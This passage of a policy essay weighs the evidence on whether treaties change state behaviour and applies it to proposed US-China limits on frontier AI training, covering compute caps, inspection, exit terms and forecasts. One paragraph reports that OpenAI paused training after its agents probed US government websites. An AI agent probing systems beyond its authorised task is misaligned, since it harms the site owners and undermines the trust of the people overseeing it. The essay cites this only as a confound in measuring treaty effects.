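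Environmental treaties mostly try to help members that fall behind. The Stimson Center's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* notes that their existing procedures explicitly exclude sanctions and that many states resist anything stronger. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization* found no meaningful provision for regional enforcement in any of the agreements it assessed on cross-border conservation areas in southern Africa, and a government with a grievance against its neighbor could do little except leave the agreement. Enforcement within each country was somewhat better because it could draw on existing conservation laws.

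Some treaties have an escape clause, which lets a government set aside a duty for a time, and some have an exit clause, which lets it leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency but has no exit clause. The Mine Ban Treaty has an exit clause but no escape clause, so Ukraine could not lawfully suspend it. In the literature that Bernauer and colleagues cite, treaties with escape clauses and other flexible terms attract more members. But these terms may also let governments avoid a duty when it matters most, so a treaty with more members does not necessarily have a larger effect.

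### Why strict treaties differ from lenient ones

*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* explains that treaty terms generally reflect compromises that all the major participants can accept. A penalty clause therefore tends to survive negotiation only if those participants expect to find it tolerable, so negotiators don't assign penalties to treaties at random.

Penalties can look more effective than they are if they keep out governments that don't plan to comply. Suppose two treaties each require a 20 percent cut in pollution. The first has sanctions, so only governments that already planned the cut join it. The second has none, and half its members planned the cut while the other half planned to do nothing. Members of the first treaty cut pollution by 20 percent on average and members of the second by 10 percent. Sanctions seem to double the effect, even though every government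 did what it had already planned.

The bias can also make sanctions look less effective than they are, if negotiators add them mainly where cheating is most tempting. For example, a treaty on technical standards might have no sanctions and improve behavior by 10 points. A treaty on dumping waste might have sanctions and also improve behavior by 10 points, but would have improved it by only 2 without them. Comparing the two treaties would suggest that sanctions have no effect, even though they added 8 points in the second.

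Nobody knows which bias is larger across treaties. Better evidence would come from a treaty whose enforcement changed while its subject and members stayed the same. The WTO is a candidate, because its appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can still appeal, but the body cannot hear the appeal. Researchers could examine whether members break more rules as a result, though the pandemic and the trade conflict between the United States and China have also changed trade policy since then.

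A treaty may also include a penalty that governments can easily avoid. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. Canada was far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol, and it never faced the penalty. Studies that record only whether a treaty provides for enforcement count such a penalty the same as one that is hard to avoid.

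The statistical evidence for sanctions in general is weak. The positive result in the 2022 review depends on two treaties, Hafner-Burton's finding on repression did not hold when Spilker and Böhmelt corrected for selection, and the later comparisons of enforceable clauses found almost no benefit. The Montreal Protocol provides stronger evidence for restricting trade with non-members, but it is only one case and it combined the restrictions with payments.

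### Monitoring and inspection

Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight or transparency mechanisms, but those categories combine very different arrangements. A government that fills in its own questionnaire faces much less scrutiny than one that admits foreign inspectors to its factories. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* describes self-reporting under the International Health Regulations. States assess their own readiness for epidemics every year, and outside evaluations are voluntary. Critics often question the self-assessments because governments can manipulate them.

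Monitoring also affects the data, as it does with human rights scores. Treaties with good oversight can appear to have more violations than treaties without oversight because inspectors find more of them.

Comparing existing treaties with and without inspectors can also miss the value of inspection because some treaties would not exist without it. According to Coe and Vaynman, some arms agreements become possible only when states find a way to inspect each other without revealing too much. If two rivals would have signed nothing without inspectors, the agreement's whole effect is due to inspection, but there is no uninspected version to compare it with. The historical evidence that inspection makes agreements possible is fairly good for weapons that are easy to hide, but there is no comparable statistical evidence that adding inspectors to an existing treaty makes members comply more.

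### Strict terms and wide membership

Political scientists have long suspected that treaties are rarely both demanding and widely joined. Downs and his colleagues gave the example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean. The governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased.

Bernauer and colleagues tested this with 211 environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and compared treaties with different features. In simplified form, their model is

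log(expected ratifications) = log(years open) + a + b₁ × Targets + b₂ × Monitoring + b₃ × Enforcement + …

Each feature equals 1 if the treaty has it and 0 otherwise. A coefficient of b means a proportional change of exp(b) − 1 in the expected number of ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues controlled for the number of years a treaty had been open, because older treaties have had more time to attract members. They also controlled for the treaty's subject and for whether it concerned a problem shared between countries.

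| Feature | Change in ratifications | Significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| An existing secretariat | −16% | No |

Specific targets seem to deter countries from ratifying, while monitoring and enforcement do not. The result for targets is fragile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 percent to 49 percent fewer ratifications, and in an earlier version of the research, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. For enforcement, the interval runs from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 44 percent more, so enforcement could still be a substantial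 deterrent. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that most enforcement provisions in these treaties may be nominal, in which case governments would have little reason to avoid them.

Their data include only treaties that governments concluded. Suppose negotiators propose ten treaties with strong penalties, and seven collapse because too few countries will accept them. The three that survive have wide support, so they may attract as many members as lenient treaties do. The trade-off would then be severe, but a study of finished treaties would not show it. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty.

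A count of ratifications also treats all countries as equal. By their count, Kyoto had 109 ratifications, well above the 64 their model predicted from the treaty's features. But the United States did not ratify it, and it set no emissions limits for most members.

Treaties can avoid some of the trade-off by setting different requirements for different members. Bernauer and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off appears only if every member must adopt the same policy. For example, suppose three countries are willing to cut pollution by 30, 20 and 5 percent. A uniform treaty that all three accept can require only 5 percent from each, a total of 15 percentage points. With separate targets, the total is 55. The 1994 sulfur protocol set separate ceilings of this kind. The disadvantage is that a government can bargain for a target it would have met anyway.

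#### Side payments

The largest estimates in the table are for assistance, which can be money or technology. Developing countries often lack the means to carry out a treaty, and assistance lowers the cost of joining. The Montreal Protocol had a fund for developing countries as well as specific targets, monitoring and enforcement. By 2006, 164 countries had ratified it.

The 648 percent figure is still far too large to be the effect of adding a fund to a treaty. It would take a treaty from 30 members to 224, which is more than the number of states in the world. The examples Bernauer and colleagues give include a European convention on transporting animals, although they describe the treaties as global and open to all. There is no reason for such a treaty to offer aid to Africa, and few African states will join it with or without aid. Treaties that offer assistance to developing countries are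 usually meant for the whole world, so their larger membership may be due more to that purpose than to the money.

The evidence that side payments bring countries into environmental treaties is moderately good, but the evidence that they change what members do is weaker. A government may ratify for the money and spend it without changing its policies. The Montreal Protocol's fund made this harder by paying the costs of complying, but researchers had no similar treaty without a fund to compare it with.

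### Small groups of states

Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties negotiated through organizations for economic cooperation, such as the OECD and the WTO, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through United Nations agencies and human rights organizations did not. Effects tended to be smaller when more countries took part in the negotiations. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties among about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories.

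Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large negotiations weaken a treaty's terms because each additional country may have objections that the others must accommodate. A small group may also consist of states that already agree, which would make strict rules easier to write but the treaty less necessary.

The differences in this comparison may also be due to subject matter rather than group size. The organizations with good results mostly negotiate about economics, where treaties do better anyway, while much of the United Nations' work concerns human rights. Some cases also do not fit the pattern. The GATT was among the best performers in the review and had well over a hundred members by the time the WTO replaced it, and every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol.

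Even if small treaties have larger effects on each member, a large treaty can achieve more in total. A treaty that makes five countries each cut emissions by 20 units removes 100 units, while one that makes 150 countries each cut by 2 removes 300. The evidence that small treaties have larger average effects is weak, and it doesn't measure total effects. When one large non-member can undo what the members achieve, whether that country joins matters more than the number of members.

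## How proposed AI agreements compare with the treaties studied

No treaty limits the training of frontier AI, so researchers can only compare proposals with the treaties they have studied. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

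### A cap on training

Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. Under the draft, a company would need permission for any training run above 10²² operations, and nobody could train above 10²⁴. The draft would also ban post-training above 10²³ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary*. (Post-training is further training after the first and usually largest run, for example to make a model better at programming.)

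The cap is far below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is 500 times the cap. DeepSeek-R1, a much smaller Chinese project, used about four times the cap by Scher and colleagues' figures. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at these scales. This would be a very deep treaty in the sense that Downs and his colleagues used the word.

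Owners would also have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows roughly what different training runs require if each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
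|---|---|---|---|
| Permission required | 10²² | 18 days | 3 |
| Limit for post-training | 10²³ | 6 months | 29 |
| Limit for all training | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 290 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 145,000 |

A run as large as Grok 4's needs a data center that is hard to hide. But 290 chips, worth about $9 million, are enough to reach the cap in 100 days, so inspectors would have to find sites 500 times smaller than that. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need five years to reach the cap, but in principle it could exceed the post-training limit in about six months. Developers might also train across many small linked clusters, though the draft would make this method harder to develop by restricting research on it.

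Verification would start with finding existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. New chips are easier to track because most pass through a few companies: Nvidia designs them, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come only from ASML. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. For a training run between the two main thresholds, the developer would have to report its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips can eventually replace some inspections, but they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first.

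This raises the problem Coe and Vaynman described again, because an inspector who can recognize a forbidden training run may also learn trade secrets or military plans. The draft would let inspectors see sensitive data only on site and under supervision. That reduces the risk, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the agreement's drawbacks. The limits on research would be even harder to verify, because a better algorithm can exist in one person's notes. The draft relies on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers to verify those limits.

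### Declaring training runs without capping them

A lighter agreement could require developers to declare large training runs and admit observers, without limiting the size of any run. MIRI proposes a similar agreement as a step towards its full draft. Under this interim agreement, the United States and China would tell each other about major runs in advance and periodically disclose what their most capable systems can do. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more generally in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check.

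Governments would probably accept a requirement to declare training runs more easily than a cap on their size, but compliance would be weak evidence that the treaty changed behavior. A company could comply by declaring a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations or one ten times larger. Declarations would change training only if someone acted on them, for example if a government stopped a dangerous run it learned about. They would also record who trained what before any cap existed, which would give researchers a baseline for measuring the effect of a later cap. Researchers have rarely had such a baseline for secret weapons programs.

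### How an agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments might loosen or end a cap on computing. It surveys treaties including the NPT, the Montreal Protocol and several missile treaties. None of them specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

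Such conditions would be hard to write for AI. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it may arrive before the risk has fallen, and companies could spend the preceding years preparing to train. If the cap were set to rise after several years without a serious AI accident, someone who wanted to prevent the increase could cause an accident. A panel of safety experts might judge the risk more accurately, but governments may not accept its conclusions.

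Finke therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 earlier international agreements, though the last missile treaty between the United States and Russia required only three months. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

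MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the other members could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A shorter notice period would help a state that leaves in order to race to build it. With four months' notice, for example, a state could announce its withdrawal, build a data center during those months, and start training on the day the notice expires. A 12-month period makes this harder, but a government that wants to be able to leave quickly may refuse to join.

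### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government has accepted a limit on AI training under any international agreement. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt national security work. About 20 states, not including the United States or China, have also issued a joint declaration on AI.

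In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. President Trump called it morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026), but it gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the government agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but they can't yet tell whether the standards will change how the companies train AI.

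The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that for this channel, both governments would first have to make companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

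Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, which suggests that it requires little of either country. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

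Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes that developers disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. It also says that people must be able to step in when a system goes wrong, but it does not propose a cap on training. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). The UN General Assembly also planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027, according to *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (Biometric Update).

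### The closest earlier treaties

A cap on AI training would depend first on the United States and China, much as the missile treaties depended on Washington and Moscow. But the Cold War superpowers didn't have to worry that a third country would soon overtake them both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Monitoring chip production would also require access to factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

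The ozone treaty is the best precedent for restraining private companies. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and even fewer develop frontier AI. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while AI developers would have to give up the more powerful models they are counting on for future profits. Governments have the power to stop AI developers. In June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A treaty would have to make governments willing to use that power against companies they see as national assets.

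The closest match for verifying an AI agreement is the inspection of civilian plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a stockpile of nerve gas has to be stored somewhere, so inspectors may find it years later. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy and hide, and the chips that trained it can be used for permitted work the next day, so inspectors would probably have to catch a violation while it was happening.

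The temptation to cheat on an AI agreement might be as large as with nuclear weapons. But the NPT let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons, while the two leading countries would have to give up the most under an AI cap. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state had to detect 33 percent of failed attempts when the gain from a secret weapon was 100. If only the gain changes, to 200, it has to detect 89 percent. Above 220, even perfect detection would not be enough. These values are invented, but they show why a treaty that works for a modestly useful weapon may fail for a decisive one.

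Trading partners usually have time to retaliate against a broken promise before the damage becomes permanent. If a secret AI project gave its owner a lasting lead within months, retaliation might come too late. Finke describes a proposed remedy in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt its work by withholding them. A victim could then retaliate quickly without training a dangerous system of its own. Finke assumes that members would not have this option and that a violation would mainly damage the violator's reputation. Simmons proposed much the same reputational mechanism for Article VIII of the IMF charter, where the estimated restraint on members was modest.

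The naval treaties between the world wars are the closest match for a limit on technology that is still developing, because they capped the size of ships that nobody had designed yet. Tonnage remained a useful measure of a battleship for some time. A cap on computing would become less effective sooner, since developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of operations. If the number they need halved each year, then after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. MIRI's draft would let a technical body lower the thresholds, and the body's director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days. But the body would also have to know which level was still safe. Britain's AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI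 could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The draft's enforcement most resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because members could deny chips to outsiders. This threat is weaker against China, because the United States already withholds its best chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200, and had ordered few of those while it tried to develop its own chips. The draft also permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Studies of treaty enforcement mostly cover milder penalties, so they offer little guidance on whether such a threat would deter anyone. The council that rules on violations would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously, so either could apparently block a ruling against itself.

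## Forecasting whether an AI agreement would constrain developers

A forecast that an AI agreement will "work" is hard to score because people could keep disagreeing about whether it did. A better question is whether, three years after an agreement takes effect, the largest training run in the United States and China is smaller than it would have been without the agreement. Inspectors could report the actual size. The size without an agreement has to be forecast, ideally by researchers who publish their estimate before the governments sign.

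Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations when the agreement starts, and forecasters had expected this number to triple each year. After three years, they would expect 2.7 × 10²⁸. If the largest run then uses only 3 × 10²⁷, it uses a ninth of the expected amount.

If developers slowed down after an agreement, the agreement would not necessarily be the cause, because AI companies also slow down for their own reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how Anthropic declined in April to release its model Mythos to the public after it found unknown weaknesses in software. No treaty required either decision. If the US and China had signed a cap in August, OpenAI's pause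 would have looked like a treaty effect in a before-and-after comparison.

Forecasters also need to specify which agreements count. *AI and the Next Global Order*, a questionnaire from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks about a multilateral treaty in force by 2035 that imposes binding obligations on frontier AI and verifies them by more than voluntary reporting. This wording defines the legal form precisely but doesn't specify which countries must join. Thirty small states could satisfy it without the United States or China, while a treaty between only those two might not count as multilateral.

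A size threshold would also help. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a draft American bill and a Chinese framework both set thresholds for the most powerful systems at around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. These thresholds determine which systems get extra scrutiny and do not cap anything, but they give the two countries a common unit.

### Choosing a reference class

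Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of past cases in some group (the reference class) that had the outcome in question. The 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues can supply very different base rates depending on the reference class. The table counts trade and finance treaties as successes because their average effect was significant. It also counts the two environmental treaties with enforcement mechanisms as successes, which is generous.

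| What one counts | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fields of law | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| All treaties | 22 of 53 | 42% |
| Treaties outside trade and finance | 2 of 33 | 6% |
| Treaties with enforcement | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| Security treaties with enforcement | 0 of 0 | None |

Counting the review's 199 estimates instead of its treaties would give yet another rate, because each treaty would count once for every estimate of its effect. If 50 of the estimates concerned one trade agreement, that agreement would determine about a quarter of the result.

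A narrower group of treaties is more relevant but has fewer cases. For the review, Hoffman and colleagues planned to compare treaties by field, enforcement and number of member states, among other things. Sorting the 53 treaties by six fields, by whether they have enforcement, and by whether they have few or many members gives 24 groups, with an average of about two treaties each. A cap on AI training between the United States and China would be a security treaty with enforcement and few members, and none of the 53 treaties is in that group.

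None of these rates is the probability that a new treaty works. Suppose half of all treaties work, and studies find a significant effect for 40 percent of those that do and mistakenly find one for 10 percent of those that don't. Studies would then find a significant effect for 25 percent of treaties, half the true success rate. The review also covers only treaties that were successfully negotiated, and a new proposal may not be.

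An AI agreement also needs wider compliance to succeed than a pollution treaty, which can do well on average even if one member in ten ignores it. If one AI developer in ten ignores a cap, that developer may build the system the others gave up.

A base rate is still useful as a starting point. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop on whether the US government would lead the development of very advanced AI. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts received data on who had led earlier innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, then discussed the question and gave their own estimates.

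### A worked forecast

An AI agreement would constrain developers only if several steps happen in sequence. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance that a step happens if the earlier ones have, and the first three steps must happen by 2035.

| Step | Central value | Range | Final result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some states conclude an agreement on frontier AI | 60% | 40–80% | 1.1–2.2% |
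| The United States and China both join | 30% | 15–60% | 0.8–3.2% |
| It limits training to less than developers would otherwise do | 20% | 5–50% | 0.4–4.1% |
| The limit holds for three years | 45% | 25–75% | 0.9–2.7% |

Multiplying the central values gives

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.016

or 1.6 percent. The last column changes one step at a time and keeps the others at their central values. With every step at the bottom of its range, the result is below 0.1 percent, and with every step at the top it is 18 percent.

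The step that matters most in this forecast is whether an agreement would include a limit on training. The forecast multiplies its steps together, so halving any of them halves the result, and this one has the widest range relative to its size. Its range is wide because the two governments could easily agree to exchange warnings or test results instead, and neither has ever accepted a cap on training. Someone surer about the limit and less sure about China would reach a different conclusion about which step matters most.

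Multiplying also goes wrong if one event could change every step at once. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a serious AI accident before 2035, and the four steps then have chances of 90, 60, 50 and 60 percent. Without an accident, they have chances of 50, 20, 10 and 40 percent. Averaged over the two cases, each step has the same chance as in the table. But the overall result is now

0.25 × 0.162 + 0.75 × 0.004 = 0.044

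or 4.4 percent, nearly three times as high. More than nine tenths of it comes from the case with an accident.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts thought it had an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies about a 31 percent chance by that year. Such an event might not lead to a treaty, because governments could instead respond with rules at home or blame each other.

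#### Strict and lenient agreements

The third and fourth steps also trade off against the second. Governments would more readily promise to declare training runs than accept a cap with inspectors. But the cap, if accepted, would be more likely to constrain developers, because violations would be easier to detect and punish.

Suppose the United States and China have a 30 percent chance of signing a lenient agreement, which would then have a 5 percent chance of reducing the size of the largest training run. They have a 3 percent chance of signing a strict agreement, which would have a 50 percent chance of doing so. Each proposal therefore has a 1.5 percent chance of reducing the largest run, but the strict one would probably reduce it by far more.

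Part of the strict agreement's advantage may be due to selection, since a government willing to admit inspectors may already have decided to slow down. Without good inspection, compliance could be worse under a strict cap than a lenient one, because each side would have more to gain from cheating.

### The sceptics' case

*AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign an agreement. It cites two cases in which, it argues, a treaty put the states that complied at a disadvantage. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty system and then built warships without limits, while its former partners had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest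 biological weapons programs in history.

The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is a stronger example than Japan's exit from the naval treaties. The naval treaties restrained battleship building for over a decade, and Japan's exit took effect two years after its announcement, so the others had time to react. Other countries couldn't react to the Soviet program because they didn't know about it. But the convention has no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence about an agreement that has them. It also constrained the United States less than the argument implies, since President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

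R Street expects AI to be worse, because the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a lawful research program looks like an unlawful one. It says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Most proposals would count chips and operations instead of parameters, which meets part of this objection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked inside laboratories and data centers, questioned staff and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. But no one has tried such inspections between rivals, and they do little about research that needs few chips.

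MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose a binding treaty, for a different reason. They want each country to share its methods for testing models and take only the precautions it would choose anyway. They would follow the example of the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, where neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Precautions that a country would take anyway are, by definition, not an effect of a treaty. Sharing testing methods could still change behavior if one side learned about a danger it had missed.

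### Whether fear of catastrophe removes the incentive to cheat

Advocates of a ban reply that the older treaties covered weapons that states wanted. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI authors, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government whose leaders understood this would have no reason to cheat and would help enforce the ban out of fear for their own lives.

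Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, similarly argues in the online magazine Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building a system that could overpower every government.

The argument depends heavily on how likely a government thinks catastrophe is. Let q be that probability, G the gain from building the system safely and L the loss from a catastrophe. If everyone else has stopped, a government gains from cheating when

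(1 − q) × G > q × L

With G = 1 and L = 9, a government expects to gain from cheating if it estimates that q is below 10 percent. Its expected gain is 0.5 if it estimates q at 5 percent, and its expected loss is 1 if it estimates q at 20 percent.

The website concedes that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It says those odds are badly wrong, but that some governments may believe them. For that case it proposes monitoring and, as a last resort, military force, and it cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

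Fear also deters cheating only if each government trusts that the others have stopped. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent but is sure its rival will build the system anyway. If it abstains, it faces the same risk and gets none of the gain, for an expected loss of 1.8. If it builds the system first and the total risk stays at 20 percent, its expected loss is 1. A frightened government may therefore race unless inspection can assure it that its rival has stopped.

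The nuclear record supports the advocates less than they suggest, because an AI ban would have to stop developers from building the banned systems, and North Korea did build nuclear weapons. The website notes that North Korea has never used them, and Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, but both points are about use.

Some evidence suggests that the two governments share a concern about AI, but little suggests that they share this particular fear. Just before the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, the official newspaper People's Daily called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and listed them with climate change as a challenge shared by both countries, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The comparison with climate change is discouraging because governments have agreed for decades that it is a shared danger, yet have still relied on each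 other to do much of the work.

Experts are also far from the advocates' view. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely it is that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 10 percent, even assuming rapid AI progress. A government that believed this number might well accept the risk, particularly if its leaders cared mostly about the next ten years. Miotti himself writes that most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously.

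### Who would enforce the limit at home

A treaty would bind governments, but companies train the models. The success of a limit therefore depends largely on whether officials can inspect a company, understand what they find and order it to stop.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the American nor the Chinese government has given one institution clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. Several American agencies are competing for the job, and the evaluation process set up by an executive order in June 2026 is voluntary. In China, at least seven ministries and agencies share the responsibility with the military. Asia Society argues that an agreement will last only if both sides have institutions that can define risks in the same terms and speak with authority.

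The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more optimistic about China. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built the world's most detailed AI rules, with mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. This shows that China can administer complicated rules. But a cap on training would have to slow its companies down, and officials might be much less willing to enforce it.

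A voluntary agreement can change little when governments face no domestic pressure to act, as with the World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with officials and other informants in four high-income countries, four years after the code's adoption. Most said that it had led to no significant change in their country's policies or regulations. Interviews cannot establish what would have happened without the code, but these informants had little reason to play down its influence.

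### Published forecasts

There are several forecasts of whether the United States and China will agree on AI limits, but none of whether such limits would change anything. Most of the forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Question about the United States and China | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% |
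| Treaty limiting artificial general intelligence, signed before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% |
| Both party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | October 2025 | 16% |
| The same by 2035 | October 2025 | 25% |

The more loosely worded forecasts have higher odds, as they should. A treaty that only monitors AI development would count for the last two rows but not the first two. All four forecasts predate the talks that the two governments agreed to hold in September 2026.

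In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35 percent chance that both countries would sign such a treaty by 2030. By August, the forecast had fallen to 26 percent, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. Only 19 people had made the January forecast, so much of the drop could come from a few of them changing their minds.

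These probabilities could replace the first three steps of the worked forecast. If an agreement to limit frontier AI has a 9 percent chance and its limit would hold 45 percent of the time, the chance of an agreement whose limit holds is about 4 percent. If some of those agreements would set limits above what developers already planned to do, 4 percent overstates the chance that an agreement would change what they do.

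Forecasters expect governments to act alone much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Respondents who expected a later date argued, among other things, that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary.

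Foreign policy specialists are pessimistic about common rules for AI. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 people's answers to the Council on Foreign Relations questionnaire. More than 80 percent rated the likely coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A plurality thought a deal between the United States and China would be the most likely cause of a binding framework, if one emerged. The ratings are not probabilities, and the sample is narrow. Of the respondents who gave these details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were at least 65 years old.

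Brandt and Segal also write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70 percent of respondents called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But the questionnaire asked how much each event would change governance if it happened, not which event was most likely to trigger change. Over 70 percent thought an accident would make governance more coherent.

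### Evidence that should change the estimate

How far an event should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the event is if the agreement will succeed than if it won't:

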